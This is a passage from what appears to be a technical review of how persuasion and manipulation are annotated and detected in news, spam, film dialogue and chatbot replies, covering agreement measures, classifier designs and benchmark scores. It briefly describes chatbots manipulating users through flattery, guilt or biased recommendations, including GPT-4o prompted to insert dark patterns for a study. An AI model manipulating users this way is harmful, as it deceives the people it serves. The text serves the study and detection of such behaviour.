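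A curator, a more experienced annotator, settled the annotators' disputes with them. The organisers then searched the whole collection for identical or nearly identical passages with different labels, which nobody would notice while working on one article at a time.

The guidelines forbade annotators from using background knowledge or checking whether claims were true. Some annotators were professional media analysts and did so anyway, which caused disagreements. The rule makes labels more consistent because annotators know different things, but it also means their agreement is not evidence of whether an appeal to fear is manipulative.

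Kong and colleagues needed a lot of discussion to agree on which comments were manipulative. Two of the researchers labelled six batches of 50 Reddit comments as rational persuasion or manipulation, and talked for one to three hours after each batch. In the last two batches they agreed on 85% to 89% of comments, with a kappa of 0.69 to 0.71. They then divided the remaining 1,700 comments between them, so only one person labelled each of these comments, which make up most of the dataset.

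### Kappa from the counts

The two AI Watchdog coders had a kappa of 0.78. Their judgements on the 150 turns divide as follows:

| | Coder 2: dark pattern | Coder 2: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: dark pattern | 40 | 7 | 47 |
| Coder 1: none | 7 | 96 | 103 |
| Total | 47 | 103 | 150 |

The coders agreed on 136 of the 150 turns, or 90.7%. Most of these were the 96 turns that both considered harmless. At least one coder flagged each of the other 54 turns, and both flagged 40 of them, or 74%.

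Kappa also depends on how common the target is. Suppose the coders had again disagreed on 14 of the 150 turns, but had both flagged only three and both passed the other 133. They would still agree on 90.7% of the turns. But each coder would now have flagged 10 turns, so chance agreement would rise from 0.57 to 0.876 and kappa would fall to 0.25. Manipulation is probably much rarer in ordinary chatbot use than in this experiment, so a high percentage of agreement on ordinary conversations would mean very little without kappa or the full table.

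### When annotators choose their own spans

Kappa requires a fixed set of items that both annotators have judged, but annotators who mark spans create their own items. One might mark "disgrace" and another "a disgrace to the nation", and there is no sensible way to count the stretches of text that neither marked. Da San Martino and colleagues therefore used gamma (γ), which accounts for both the position and the label of each span and allows one annotator's spans to overlap.

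Software first pairs up the two annotators' spans. A pair costs more the further apart its positions are, and more again if the labels differ, and a span without a partner also has a cost. The software finds the pairing with the lowest total cost, called the observed disorder, and compares it with the disorder to expect if the spans had been placed at random:

γ = 1 − observed disorder / expected disorder

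A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Da San Martino and colleagues tried this on six articles with four professional annotators, and gamma for spans and labels together was only 0.31. They responded by adding a second stage, in which each pair of annotators met a consolidator to go through every instance and agree on final labels. The full corpus of 451 articles took 395 hours of work and gave these results:

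| Comparison | γ for spans alone | γ for spans and labels |
|---|---|---|
| First pair of annotators, before discussion | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Second pair of annotators, before discussion | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Each annotator against the final labels | 0.42 to 0.76 | 0.39 to 0.74 |

Including the labels in the calculation lowers gamma only slightly, so annotators who found the same passage usually gave it the same label. The main problem was missed instances. In the first stage, 11,122 instances were found by only one of the two annotators, and the teams kept 5,921 of them. By these counts, roughly four-fifths of the 7,485 instances in the finished corpus were each missed by one of two trained professionals.

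The figures in the last row are higher partly because the annotators helped choose the final labels. They measure how much discussion changed each person's annotations, not how well people agree when working separately. Later corpora often report this same comparison, which makes agreement look higher. Da San Martino and colleagues report an average gamma of 0.6 for the 2020 competition data, and *ProBel* (2026), which covers propaganda in Arabic and English, reports 0.546 and 0.535.

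Stefanovitch and Piskorski used a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and can handle many annotators. Alpha was 0.342 before curation, well below the recommended minimum of 0.667. Alpha between the two curators was 0.588, a rough indication of how consistent the finished labels are.

Agreement also varied widely between techniques. When two annotators had marked almost the same passage, they disagreed about loaded language only 4% of the time and about appeals to hypocrisy 2.5% of the time, but about whataboutism and red herring 50% of the time and about repetition 44% of the time. Stefanovitch and Piskorski partly blame the definition of repetition, which combines two quite different ideas, a problem that more annotator training won't fix.

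Piskorski and colleagues found similar difficulties in the Slavic corpus. Their annotators struggled most with distractions and simplifications, and with deliberate vagueness, which requires noticing that something is missing. Two people labelled each document and a curator corrected the labels, but the researchers published no agreement coefficient, so users of the corpus have to trust the curators without knowing how much they had to correct.

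### Finding enough examples

Manipulation is uncommon in most text. If one dialogue in a hundred were manipulative, annotators would have to read 50,000 to find 500. Researchers therefore usually use software to pick out likely candidates first.

Wang and colleagues started with 220,579 conversational exchanges from 617 film scripts. They asked GPT-4 to flag manipulative dialogues, without giving it any examples, and then checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged. They accepted 464, about a third, and rejected the other 914 as false alarms. If they had relied on GPT-4's labels alone, most of the dialogues labelled manipulative would have been mislabelled.

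The researchers trained a smaller language model, BERT, on all 1,378 checked dialogues, including the false alarms, so that it would learn to tell manipulation from conversation that was merely hostile. BERT then selected 3,739 dialogues from all those GPT-4 had flagged. A separate search for 175 phrases common in manipulative talk, such as "nobody cares about me", found another 1,406. After removing duplicates and broken scenes, the researchers had 4,876 dialogues for people to label.

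Seventeen students labelled the dialogues, with three annotators for each. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative at all was 0.596 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Wang and colleagues call this moderate and say they expected it for such a subjective question. A quality review left 4,000 dialogues, which they released in two versions. One uses the majority's answer for all 4,000, and the other keeps only the 2,915 on which all three annotators agreed.

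Annotators agreed less often on which technique was used than on whether a dialogue was manipulative. A majority judged about 70% of the 4,000 dialogues manipulative, but only 54% received a technique label, which required two annotators to choose the same technique.

Filtering lowers the cost of annotation but distorts the dataset in two ways. The 70% share of manipulative dialogues is a result of the filter, not an estimate of how often film characters manipulate each other. More seriously, the annotators never saw any manipulation that both GPT-4 and the phrase list missed, so the dataset probably has too few of the subtle cases that are most important for training a detector. The Reddit comments that Kong and colleagues selected with language models have the same weakness.

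### Experts, crowd workers and text written to order

Most of these projects used trained annotators, who can learn a long list of techniques and discuss hard cases. But they are expensive and there are few of them, so a labelling habit they share can affect a whole dataset. In the AI Watchdog study and in Kong and colleagues' work, the annotators were researchers on the project, who presumably knew better than most people what they were looking for.

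Crowd workers, who are recruited online and paid by the task, are cheaper and more numerous than specialists. Da San Martino and colleagues rejected them partly because they would need training, and partly because people in preliminary experiments were unlikely to call even a blatant text propaganda if they agreed with it. This is a strong objection to using crowd workers to label political techniques. It matters less when researchers want to know whether ordinary users find a chatbot's message manipulative, since a large and varied group may judge that better than two specialists.

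Some projects now show annotators a language model's suggestions. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) cites evidence that models can reduce the cost of labelling and improve agreement, but can also be more systematically biased than people, especially on politics. Annotators who see the same suggestion may also agree because they both accepted it. For *PropaInsight* (2024), annotators received GPT-4's suggestions when describing the feelings that propaganda evokes. Only one person did each task, so the researchers could not calculate agreement.

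The third source is text written to order, where the instruction to the writer serves as the label. In the AI Watchdog experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use a particular dark pattern at set points in a conversation and to be helpful everywhere else. This method can produce any number of examples, even of rare techniques, without anyone labelling them by hand, but the labels are not always right. Each coder found a dark pattern in 45 of the 51 sampled turns that were supposed to contain one, and they agreed on 40 of those. Each coder flagged only two of the 99 neutral turns.

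Annotators agree more easily on such text because they and the writer work from nearly the same description. For the biased hotel recommendation, the instruction fixed how many sentences each hotel would get. The researchers defined this bias for their classifier as an "obvious imbalance", such as several sentences for one option and one for the other. The instruction in effect puts the evidence for the label into the text. The neutral turns also contain few borderline cases, because the model had been told to be helpful in them.

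Manipulation in ordinary use doesn't come from such an instruction. A chatbot trained to keep users engaged might mix a little flattery into sound advice, or favour a product by leaving out one drawback. The coders' kappa of 0.78 on generated turns is higher than the 0.596 for film dialogues, as one would expect, but the two studies also differed in their definitions, their annotators and how common the target was. Film dialogue also differs from ordinary manipulation, because screenwriters usually want the audience to notice what a character is doing. Generated examples are useful for training a classifier and checking that it works at all, but researchers need real conversations that nobody wrote to fit the definitions to find out how well it works in practice.

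### Error or a real difference in judgement

Low agreement could mean that some annotators were wrong or that the text supports more than one reading. Stefanovitch and Piskorski concluded that most disagreements in their project were errors, because annotators had not followed the definitions. For example, some took "simplification" literally and applied it to anything that seemed too simple. But the researchers also found that people from different cultures perceived loaded language differently, and disagreements of that kind are harder to call errors.

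High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that their labels are accurate, because they can share the same misunderstanding. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) had an expert in argumentation re-label a sample of memes each week while two professional teams worked through 22 techniques. In the larger team, individual annotators agreed poorly with the expert, with an average kappa between 0.13 and 0.38 depending on the session. After the annotators had discussed their labels, it rose to between 0.46 and 0.61. Yet in sessions where the annotators agreed more with each other, they were not reliably closer to the expert. There were too few sessions to rule out a modest connection, and the expert was one person who could also be wrong.

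The errors that remained after discussion were mostly omissions. The teams missed 1,102 techniques that the expert found, labelled 706 that the expert considered absent, and found the right passage but named the wrong technique in 193 cases. Weekly feedback quickly reduced the number of wrongly added labels, but the omissions persisted. Bassi and colleagues suggest that wrong labels come from misunderstood definitions, which an expert can explain, and that omissions have more varied causes, including tiredness, bias and different readings of the meme.

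Most disagreement about technique labels, then, is probably error, and discussion is a reasonable remedy. But people can disagree about whether a text is manipulative without either making an error. Two people can agree that the companion app's plea appeals to guilt but disagree about whether it is manipulative, because one thinks manipulation has to be hidden. A curator who picks one answer has chosen a definition, but in the dataset that choice will look like a fact about the text.

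One alternative is to keep every annotator's label. Bassi and colleagues released the individual labels alongside the agreed labels and the expert's. Developers can then train a classifier to predict what share of people would call a message manipulative, and check whether its mistakes are on cases where the annotators also disagreed. The unanimous version of MentalManip, by contrast, keeps only the dialogues on which all annotators agreed, leaving out 1,085 dialogues, more than a quarter of the total. These are presumably the hardest ones, so a classifier tested on this version is likely to look better than it is.

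Keeping every annotator's label also keeps the careless ones. When one of three annotators disagrees with the others about a dialogue, that person might have a different view of manipulation or might have read too fast, and researchers can't tell which from the label alone. They could find out by showing annotators each other's labels and recording who changes their mind and why. Annotators already have this kind of discussion in consolidation meetings, but most projects keep only the final label.

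## Building and testing the classifier

Developers build persuasion classifiers in three main ways. They fit a simple model to counts of wording features, fine-tune an existing language model on labeled text, or prompt a large language model with definitions of the techniques. The classifiers are much better at detecting that a passage uses some technique than at identifying which one, and they are worst at identifying rare techniques.

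### Counting features of the wording

Proppy is a system designed to rank news articles by how propagandistic they are. Jáñez-Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2025), in *On persuasion in spam email*, rebuilt it to look for persuasion in spam. It works in four steps:

1. The software turns a text into a list of numbers. Some show how often particular short sequences of words or letters occur, with more weight for sequences that are rare in other texts. Others count words from lists associated with propaganda, or measure vocabulary, readability, sentiment and moral language.
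2. A logistic regression model multiplies each number x by a weight w and adds the results to a constant b, which gives z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …
3. The model converts this total into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).
4. The software flags the text if p is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

During training, the software adjusts the weights until p is high for texts labelled as propaganda and low for the rest. Anyone can then check the weights to see which features raised the probability. The 15 scores of the Persuasion Index could be inputs to the same kind of model. But counting loses most of the context, so the words "could kill you" produce the same numbers in a true warning about a heart attack as in a threat.

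### Fine-tuning an encoder

An encoder is a language model that converts text into numbers representing its meaning, instead of writing a reply. RoBERTa is a widely used encoder for English, and XLM-RoBERTa covers many languages. Their developers trained them on a huge amount of ordinary text, so adapting ("fine-tuning") them takes far fewer labelled examples than training a new model.

For the 2025 competition on Slavic languages, Piskorski and colleagues supplied a simple classifier of this kind as a baseline for the teams to beat:

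1. The software splits a paragraph into tokens and cuts off anything beyond a maximum length.
2. XLM-RoBERTa converts the tokens into a list of numbers.
3. A final layer turns those numbers into 25 separate probabilities, one for each technique. They need not add up to 1, so several can be high at once, or none.
4. The software assigns every technique whose probability is above 0.3.

Training compares each probability with the human label. The usual measure of error for this design is binary cross-entropy:

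loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the annotators assigned the technique and 0 if they didn't. If the model gives "appeal to fear" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the label is there and 2.30 when it isn't, so a confident mistake costs about 20 times as much as a confident success. The software adds up the losses for all the labels and changes the model's weights to reduce the total.

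If only one paragraph in a hundred contains a straw man, the model can keep its loss low by giving that label a small probability everywhere, and the probability may never reach the usual threshold of 0.5, even for a clear case. Developers can set a separate threshold for each label, using labelled data that they kept out of training. A rare label might need a threshold of 0.1 and a common one 0.5. However, if that data contains only five examples of a technique, the chosen threshold may suit only those five.

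Thresholds also need to change with the kind of text. In *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3*, Hromadka and Smoleň (2023) set one threshold for languages in their training data and another for languages outside it.

### Prompting a language model

Sawiński and colleagues, from the Poznań University of Economics and Business, asked a language model 25 separate yes-or-no questions about each paragraph, one for each persuasion technique. Each prompt defined the technique and gave one example. Asking about all the techniques in a single prompt frequently produced answers that the software couldn't read. The model had to write a short explanation before each answer, because models often answer better when they reason in writing first.

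The best of their three models, GPT-4.1-mini, found 78% of the techniques the annotators had marked. But its precision was 0.15, so about 17 of every 20 labels it assigned were wrong. The researchers could not raise the threshold to reduce these errors, as they could have with an encoder, because they failed to get reliable probabilities from the models.

In *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates*, Jose and Greenstadt (2025) also had models reason before answering. They split the techniques into two groups and wrote a separate prompt for each, to avoid overloading the model with 25 definitions at once.

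### Marking the exact words

Any of these classifiers can label a whole paragraph. To mark the exact words, developers usually have an encoder tag every token: B for the beginning of a span, I for inside it, and O for outside. In "Please don't leave, I need you", the appeal "I need you" would get the tags B, I, I, and the other words would get O. Many systems add a conditional random field, a layer that discourages impossible sequences, such as an I directly after an O, by scoring the sequence of tags as a whole.

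Loginova (2025), in *Fine‐Tuned Transformers for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, used an encoder to predict the technique for each token. With a prompted model, the developer can ask for a word-for-word quotation of the evidence and search for it in the original text. The search locates the passage and also exposes quotations the model made up.

### Micro-F1 and macro-F1

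A classifier with many labels has an F1 score for each label, and there are two common ways to calculate an overall score. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all labels and calculates one score from them. Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

Suppose a classifier checks 200 chatbot replies for three techniques. F1 can be calculated directly from the counts as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN):

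| Technique | Replies containing it | Found (TP) | False alarms (FP) | Missed (FN) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 80 | 72 | 8 | 8 | 0.90 |
| Guilt | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.29 |
| False urgency | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.00 |
| All decisions pooled | 100 | 74 | 10 | 26 | 0.80 (micro-F1) |

Macro-F1 is (0.90 + 0.29 + 0.00) / 3, or 0.40. Micro-F1 is 0.80, and accuracy is 94%, since 564 of the 600 yes-or-no decisions were right. Both are high even though the classifier missed 18 of the 20 appeals to guilt and false urgency, which are probably the techniques an auditor cares about most.

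### Scores in the competitions

The 2020 competition run by Da San Martino and colleagues had separate tasks for finding propaganda and naming the technique used. In the first task, teams marked the spans of propaganda in news articles, with partial credit for partly correct spans. The winning team, Hitachi, combined several pre-trained language models and scored an F1 of 0.52. In the second task, the organisers supplied the correct spans and teams named the technique in each, with a best F1 of 0.62. In a new article, the spans aren't marked in advance, so errors in finding them add to errors in naming the techniques.

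ApplicaAI, the team that won the second task, scored 0.77 on loaded language but only 0.08 on the label that merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum. Its system automatically labelled additional text and trained on it along with the human-labelled text. This adds training examples without more human labelling, but it can also reinforce the system's mistakes.

Teams could submit predictions for the development articles as often as they liked and see their score each time. The team that led the span task on these articles, with an F1 of 0.53, came 25th on the test articles with 0.36, and the second-placed team fell to 18th. The organisers suspected that the systems had overfitted to peculiarities of the development articles. A score is therefore much more convincing if the developers could not check it repeatedly while building the system.

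In *SemEval-2023 Task 3*, Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) made the test harder by keeping three of the nine languages secret until the testing phase. Hromadka and Smoleň trained one large encoder on all the available languages, and it ranked first in six of the nine languages, including two of the secret ones.

The 2025 competition again had one task for detecting persuasion and another for naming the techniques used, this time in whole paragraphs. The table shows the best score in each language. The third column, calculated from the organisers' counts, gives the detection score of a program that flags every paragraph.

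| Language | Paragraphs with a technique | Detection F1 if every paragraph is flagged | Best detection F1 | Best micro-F1 for naming | Best macro-F1 for naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 54% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Croatian | 46% | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Polish | 63% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Russian | 75% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Slovene | 32% | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

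Piskorski and colleagues call detection at this level relatively simple, with scores around 0.9. In Slovene, the best system did far better than flagging every paragraph would, but in Russian it did hardly better, because three-quarters of the paragraphs contained a technique. The high Croatian score comes from only 74 paragraphs.

No system reached a score of 0.5 for naming techniques in any language. Systems scored higher on common techniques such as name calling and loaded language, and low on distractions and simplifications. The organisers concluded that performance was "below usable levels" even for the easier techniques.

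Which method looked better depended on how F1 was averaged. Jose and Greenstadt's prompted models had the best macro-F1 in four of the five languages, while fine-tuned encoders had the best micro-F1 in three. This is probably because encoders must be trained on examples of every technique, and there are few examples of the rare ones, while a prompted model is given a definition of each. The baseline encoder's micro-F1 in Croatian was 0.44, but its macro-F1 was 0.21.

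*Overview of Touché 2026* describes a new task in an annual series on argumentation, in which systems decide whether an argument follows a valid pattern or commits a fallacy. A classifier that did this well could separate some sound appeals from unsound ones, though an argument with a valid pattern can still rest on a false premise.

### A system that rewrote its own definitions

Sawiński and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms from their prompted models in two ways, by rewriting the definitions, as described earlier, and by fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning, they had GPT-4.1-mini write an explanation for each human label, then trained the same model on the labels and explanations together. They included two negative examples for every positive one to make the model less likely to give a positive label.

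Fine-tuning raised precision from 0.15 to 0.38 but cut recall from 0.78 to 0.26, so the fine-tuned model missed about three-quarters of the techniques, and most of its detections were still wrong. Micro-F1 improved and macro-F1 fell, which suggests the gains were mainly on common techniques. Adding the rewritten definitions recovered some of the lost recall and gave the best overall results.

Rewriting a definition can make it too broad, a problem these scores don't measure. The original definition of casting doubt covered attacks on someone's credibility. The new one also includes questioning a claim by asking for missing information. This may match the annotators' labels more closely, but a chatbot that asks a user for the source of a statistic would now count as casting doubt. When developers let a model revise definitions to fit the labels, they also need someone to check that each definition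 still describes the technique.

The researchers report top-three places in seven of ten rankings, but some of those came from runs submitted after the deadline. In the official table, their system had a macro-F1 of 0.29 in Polish and between 0.02 and 0.05 in the other four languages.

### Separating manipulation from rational persuasion

Kong and colleagues asked three language models to classify each of their 1,887 Reddit comments as rational persuasion or manipulation, the distinction that matters most for chatbots. They tried a prompt with definitions only (zero-shot), one with a few labelled examples (few-shot), and one that told the model to think step by step (chain-of-thought).

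The most accurate model was GPT-4.1:

| GPT-4.1 prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| With examples | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Step by step | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

A program that labeled every comment rational would have an accuracy of 0.62. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 0.58 with definitions only. For GPT-4.1 with definitions only, the published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 360 of the 1,165 rational comments, or 31%. Adding examples reduced this to about 23%, but the model then missed more of the manipulation.

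For the more detailed task, Kong and colleagues gave the models only comments of one type at a time and asked which technique each used. They left out comments that fitted no technique, and also appeals to authority and status quo bias, which had too few examples. That left four techniques of each type. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku with examples, scored as follows:

| Type of comment | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Accuracy of always choosing the commonest technique |
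|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Manipulation | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Each comment had exactly one technique, so accuracy and micro-F1 are the same. For manipulation, accuracy understates what the model could do. The model was barely more accurate than a program that always answered "negative emotional appeal", but its macro-F1 was 0.49. The program's would be about 0.20, because it would never find the other three techniques.

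The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### SELF-PERCEPT and its scores per label

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses two prompts to try to improve detection. With the first, the model lists what each person says and does, including any mismatch between their words and their behaviour. With the second, it uses this list to judge whether there is manipulation, and of what kind. The method draws on self-perception theory in psychology, which holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing how they behave.

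They tested this on 220 conversations between three people from the reality show *Survivor*, and on the film dialogues of MentalManip. With GPT-4o, their method had a reported F1 of 0.37 for naming the technique on *Survivor*, compared with 0.34 for chain-of-thought prompting and 0.16 for a zero-shot prompt. On the film dialogues, the corresponding figures were 0.47, 0.43 and 0.38.

The scores per label on the film dialogues look very different:

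| Technique | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Evasion | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Feigning innocence | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Rationalisation | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Playing the victim | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Playing the servant | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shaming or belittlement | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Intimidation | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Brandishing anger | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Accusation | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Persuasion or seduction | 0.06 | 0.37 |
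| Average of the 11 scores | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Overall F1 reported | 0.47 | 0.19 |

Khanna and colleagues describe their overall score as macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the 11 labels. Llama's overall score is close to that average, but GPT-4o's is higher than every one of its label scores, so it can't be their average. Similarly, the *Survivor* F1 of 0.37 is higher than both the precision (0.31) and the recall (0.20), which is impossible if all three are averages over the same labels. The cause may be harmless, such as different averaging methods in different columns, but until it is known, the GPT-4o results are weak evidence that the method works.

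The comparison between prompts is also uneven because SELF-PERCEPT's second prompt asks for only one technique, while the other prompts ask for every technique present. This difference could raise SELF-PERCEPT's precision and lower its recall, whether or not its first step helps. The *Survivor* data has only about ten examples of each technique, so one more correct answer raises recall for that technique by about ten percentage points.

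A prompted model can flag a technique far more often than it occurs. With a zero-shot prompt, Llama found 85% of the denials in the film dialogues, but only 4% of the dialogues it flagged for denial contained one.

### Moving to a new kind of text

Most of the labelled text comes from news and politics, so a classifier for chatbots has to work on text unlike its training data. Jáñez-Martino and colleagues measured the effect of such a change. They labelled 1,075 sentences from spam emails with eight techniques from the news list, and then fine-tuned RoBERTa on news sentences, on spam sentences, and on both. They tested every version on the same 422 spam sentences:

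| Training data | F1 for finding persuasive sentences | Macro-F1 for naming techniques |
|---|---|---|
| News only | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Spam only | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| News and spam | 0.83 | 0.36 |

A classifier trained on 653 sentences of spam was better at finding persuasive sentences than one trained on 3,892 sentences of news. Training on both worked better still, although the score varied a good deal over ten repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The news data had a mixed effect on identifying specific techniques, raising F1 for name calling from 0.10 to 0.48 but lowering it for appeal to authority from 0.59 to 0.21. These figures are rough because the test data contained only six examples of name calling and ten of appeal to authority.

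The researchers attribute the difficulty partly to how the two kinds of text address the reader. A spam email is short and addresses the reader as "you", as a chatbot does, so a classifier trained only on news will probably transfer badly to chatbots too. A few hundred labelled chatbot replies might therefore be more useful than several thousand more news articles.

Jáñez-Martino and colleagues trained the feature-counting model on whole news articles and applied it to whole emails. The version that counted only words and letters had an F1 of 0.37 at the usual threshold of 0.5, and 0.70 at a threshold of 0.05. Someone who kept the threshold from the news data would have concluded that the model hardly worked on email. But the improvement might only mean that most of the emails were persuasive, since lowering the threshold makes the model flag more of them.

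Prompted models avoid part of this problem because they don't need training examples from either domain. In the 2025 competition, the texts were parliamentary debates in every language except Russian, and the baseline encoder's macro-F1 fell from 0.10 in Polish to 0.01 in Russian. Jose and Greenstadt's prompted models fell from 0.32 to 0.21, which was still the best score in Russian. Training examples can't explain that drop of a third, since the models used none. The Russian texts may have been harder, or the Russian annotators may have applied the definitions differently. A developer who prompts a model still has to label some text from the new domain to find out how well the model works there.

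### What to ask for before trusting a classifier

Anyone considering a persuasion classifier should first ask for its score on each label and the number of test examples behind each score. A single average can hide complete failure on a label such as guilt or false urgency, and a good score on five examples may be luck. It also helps to know how a trivial program would score, such as one that flags everything or always gives the most common label.

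They should also compare the classifier with a person. Kong and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of about 0.7 on whether a comment was manipulative. The published scores for GPT-4.1, when given examples, imply a kappa of about 0.48 with the human labels. The two figures cover different comments, but they suggest that the model agreed with the annotators clearly less than the annotators agreed with each other. Ideally, a new person would label the same test items as the classifier, using the same instructions.

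The test should include topics, outlets, languages and dates that were not in the training data. Developers often split a collection at random, which puts articles from the same outlet about the same events in both the training and test data. A classifier can then do well by recognising an outlet's style or a politician's name. The propaganda articles that Jáñez-Martino and colleagues used to train the feature-counting model all came from ten outlets, and their labels depended on the outlet. In the 2020 competition, the test articles came from the same outlets as the training articles. Those results are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier would work on a new outlet, or on news written several years later.

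Training can reduce this reliance on topic. The Poznań group trained a separate system for detecting persuasion on pairs of texts, each containing a persuasive passage and a GPT-4 rewrite with the same meaning in neutral language. Both texts had the same topic, so the system had to distinguish them by style. According to Piskorski and colleagues, this training method probably explains why the system was the best in the competition at detecting persuasion.

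Finally, an evaluation should report the classifier's false-alarm rate on sincere emotional and political speech, measured in a separate test on material such as condolences, apologies, accurate medical warnings, and political speeches that support their claims with evidence. Without this test, a classifier could score well by treating any strong feeling as manipulation. The false-alarm rate matters even more where manipulation is rare.

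One dialogue that Khanna and colleagues present as a success shows why such a test is necessary. Three *Survivor* contestants congratulate each other on solving a puzzle, and one says, "We make a great team." The model called the conversation harmless with a chain-of-thought prompt but manipulative with SELF-PERCEPT, and the researchers count the second answer as correct. Someone who had watched the episode might know that a contestant had a hidden motive, but the transcript contains only praise and thanks. A classifier that flags this dialogue may also flag a chatbot that sincerely congratulates a user on passing an exam.

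## Detecting persuasion in AI-written text

Researchers have tested most persuasion classifiers on text written by people, but anyone auditing a chatbot needs a classifier that works on AI-written text. Modzelewski and colleagues made what they believe is the first direct comparison of the two. They found that AI-written persuasion is easier to detect than human-written persuasion when it is overt, but harder when it is subtle. This evidence is limited because the test includes no neutral AI-written text, and a third of its English "non-persuasive" texts are probably failed attempts to persuade someone.

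### Building Persuaficial

The researchers call their collection Persuaficial. They started with human-written text from three sources:

- paragraphs from news articles in English, French, German, Italian, Polish and Russian, which annotators had labelled for the 2023 competition;
- English posts on X by diplomats and authorities of China, Russia, the United States and the European Union;
- English arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

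They drew 500 persuasive and 500 non-persuasive texts from each source, and from each language in the case of news. (German had only 420 non-persuasive texts, so they took 580 persuasive ones.) Four language models then wrote four new versions of every persuasive text:

- **Paraphrase:** the same meaning and the same strength of persuasion in different words.
- **Subtle rewrite:** the same meaning, with persuasion that is harder to notice.
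- **Intensified rewrite:** the same meaning, with stronger persuasion.
- **Open-ended text:** a new persuasive text that the model wrote from a neutral one-sentence summary, without seeing the original.

The models were GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Each original has 16 AI versions, and the collection has about 65,000 AI texts, 24,000 of them in English.

Two trained annotators checked samples of the English material. Both accepted about 91% of 200 summaries as factually faithful. They then judged whether each of 400 AI texts kept the facts, was persuasive and followed the instruction. Both accepted 88% of these texts on all three points, and almost 98% on persuasion alone. Most of the rejected texts had only minor factual changes.

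### Scores for each kind of text

The same four models then acted as detectors. Each received a definition of persuasion and the names of six groups of techniques, but no labelled examples. It answered yes or no for each text, with instructions to answer no when unsure.

Across the three English sources and four detectors, F1 was an average of 20% lower for subtle rewrites than for the human originals. It was less than 1% lower for paraphrases, 5% higher for intensified rewrites, and 10% higher for open-ended texts. These are relative differences, so a 20% drop would take a score from 0.75 to 0.60.

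The averages conceal large differences between detectors. These are the F1 scores for English news, averaged over the four models that wrote the AI versions:

| Detector | Human original | Paraphrase | Subtle | Intensified | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
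| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The detectors score almost the same on human text, but their scores on subtle rewrites range from 0.40 to 0.65. Comparing them on human text alone would not reveal this difference. The other five languages show the same pattern. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, scored between 0.42 and 0.46 on subtle rewrites and above 0.90 on open-ended texts in all five.

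The subtle rewrites that were hardest to detect came from different models depending on the source text. For all four detectors, Gemma's were the hardest when the source was diplomats' posts, and Llama's were the hardest when it was ChangeMyView.

Modzelewski and colleagues suggest that open-ended texts are easy to detect because a model told to be persuasive overdoes the obvious cues. This would help in detecting crude propaganda but would help less with chatbots, since a company that wanted to influence its users discreetly would presumably not ask for obvious persuasion.

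The paraphrases are the fairest comparison between human and AI authors because they are meant to change the author but keep the persuasion the same. Paraphrasing barely changed the scores. A subtle rewrite changes both the author and the tone, and the collection has no subtle rewrites by people for comparison. The results therefore support the claim that subtle persuasion is hard to detect, but not the claim that AI persuasion is harder to detect than equally subtle human persuasion.

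### Comparing the detectors with a program that flags everything

Each English test contains 500 persuasive texts and 500 non-persuasive ones. A program that called every text persuasive would have 500 true positives, 500 false positives and no misses, for an F1 of 1,000 / 1,500, or 0.667. On the human arguments from ChangeMyView, the four detectors scored 0.62, 0.65, 0.66 and 0.67. None did meaningfully better than the program, and all four did worse on subtle news rewrites.

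A detector that scores below 0.667 can still be useful, because when half the texts are persuasive, F1 tends to be higher for detectors that flag often. How often a detector flags persuasive and non-persuasive texts is more informative. Modzelewski and colleagues' main results give only F1, but the design of their test makes it possible to calculate both rates.

All the non-persuasive texts are human-written, and each detector's answers for them are the same in every test on a given source. The number of false positives (FP) is therefore fixed, and only the number of true positives (TP) changes. With 500 persuasive texts, the formula for F1 becomes:

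F1 = 2TP / (TP + FP + 500)

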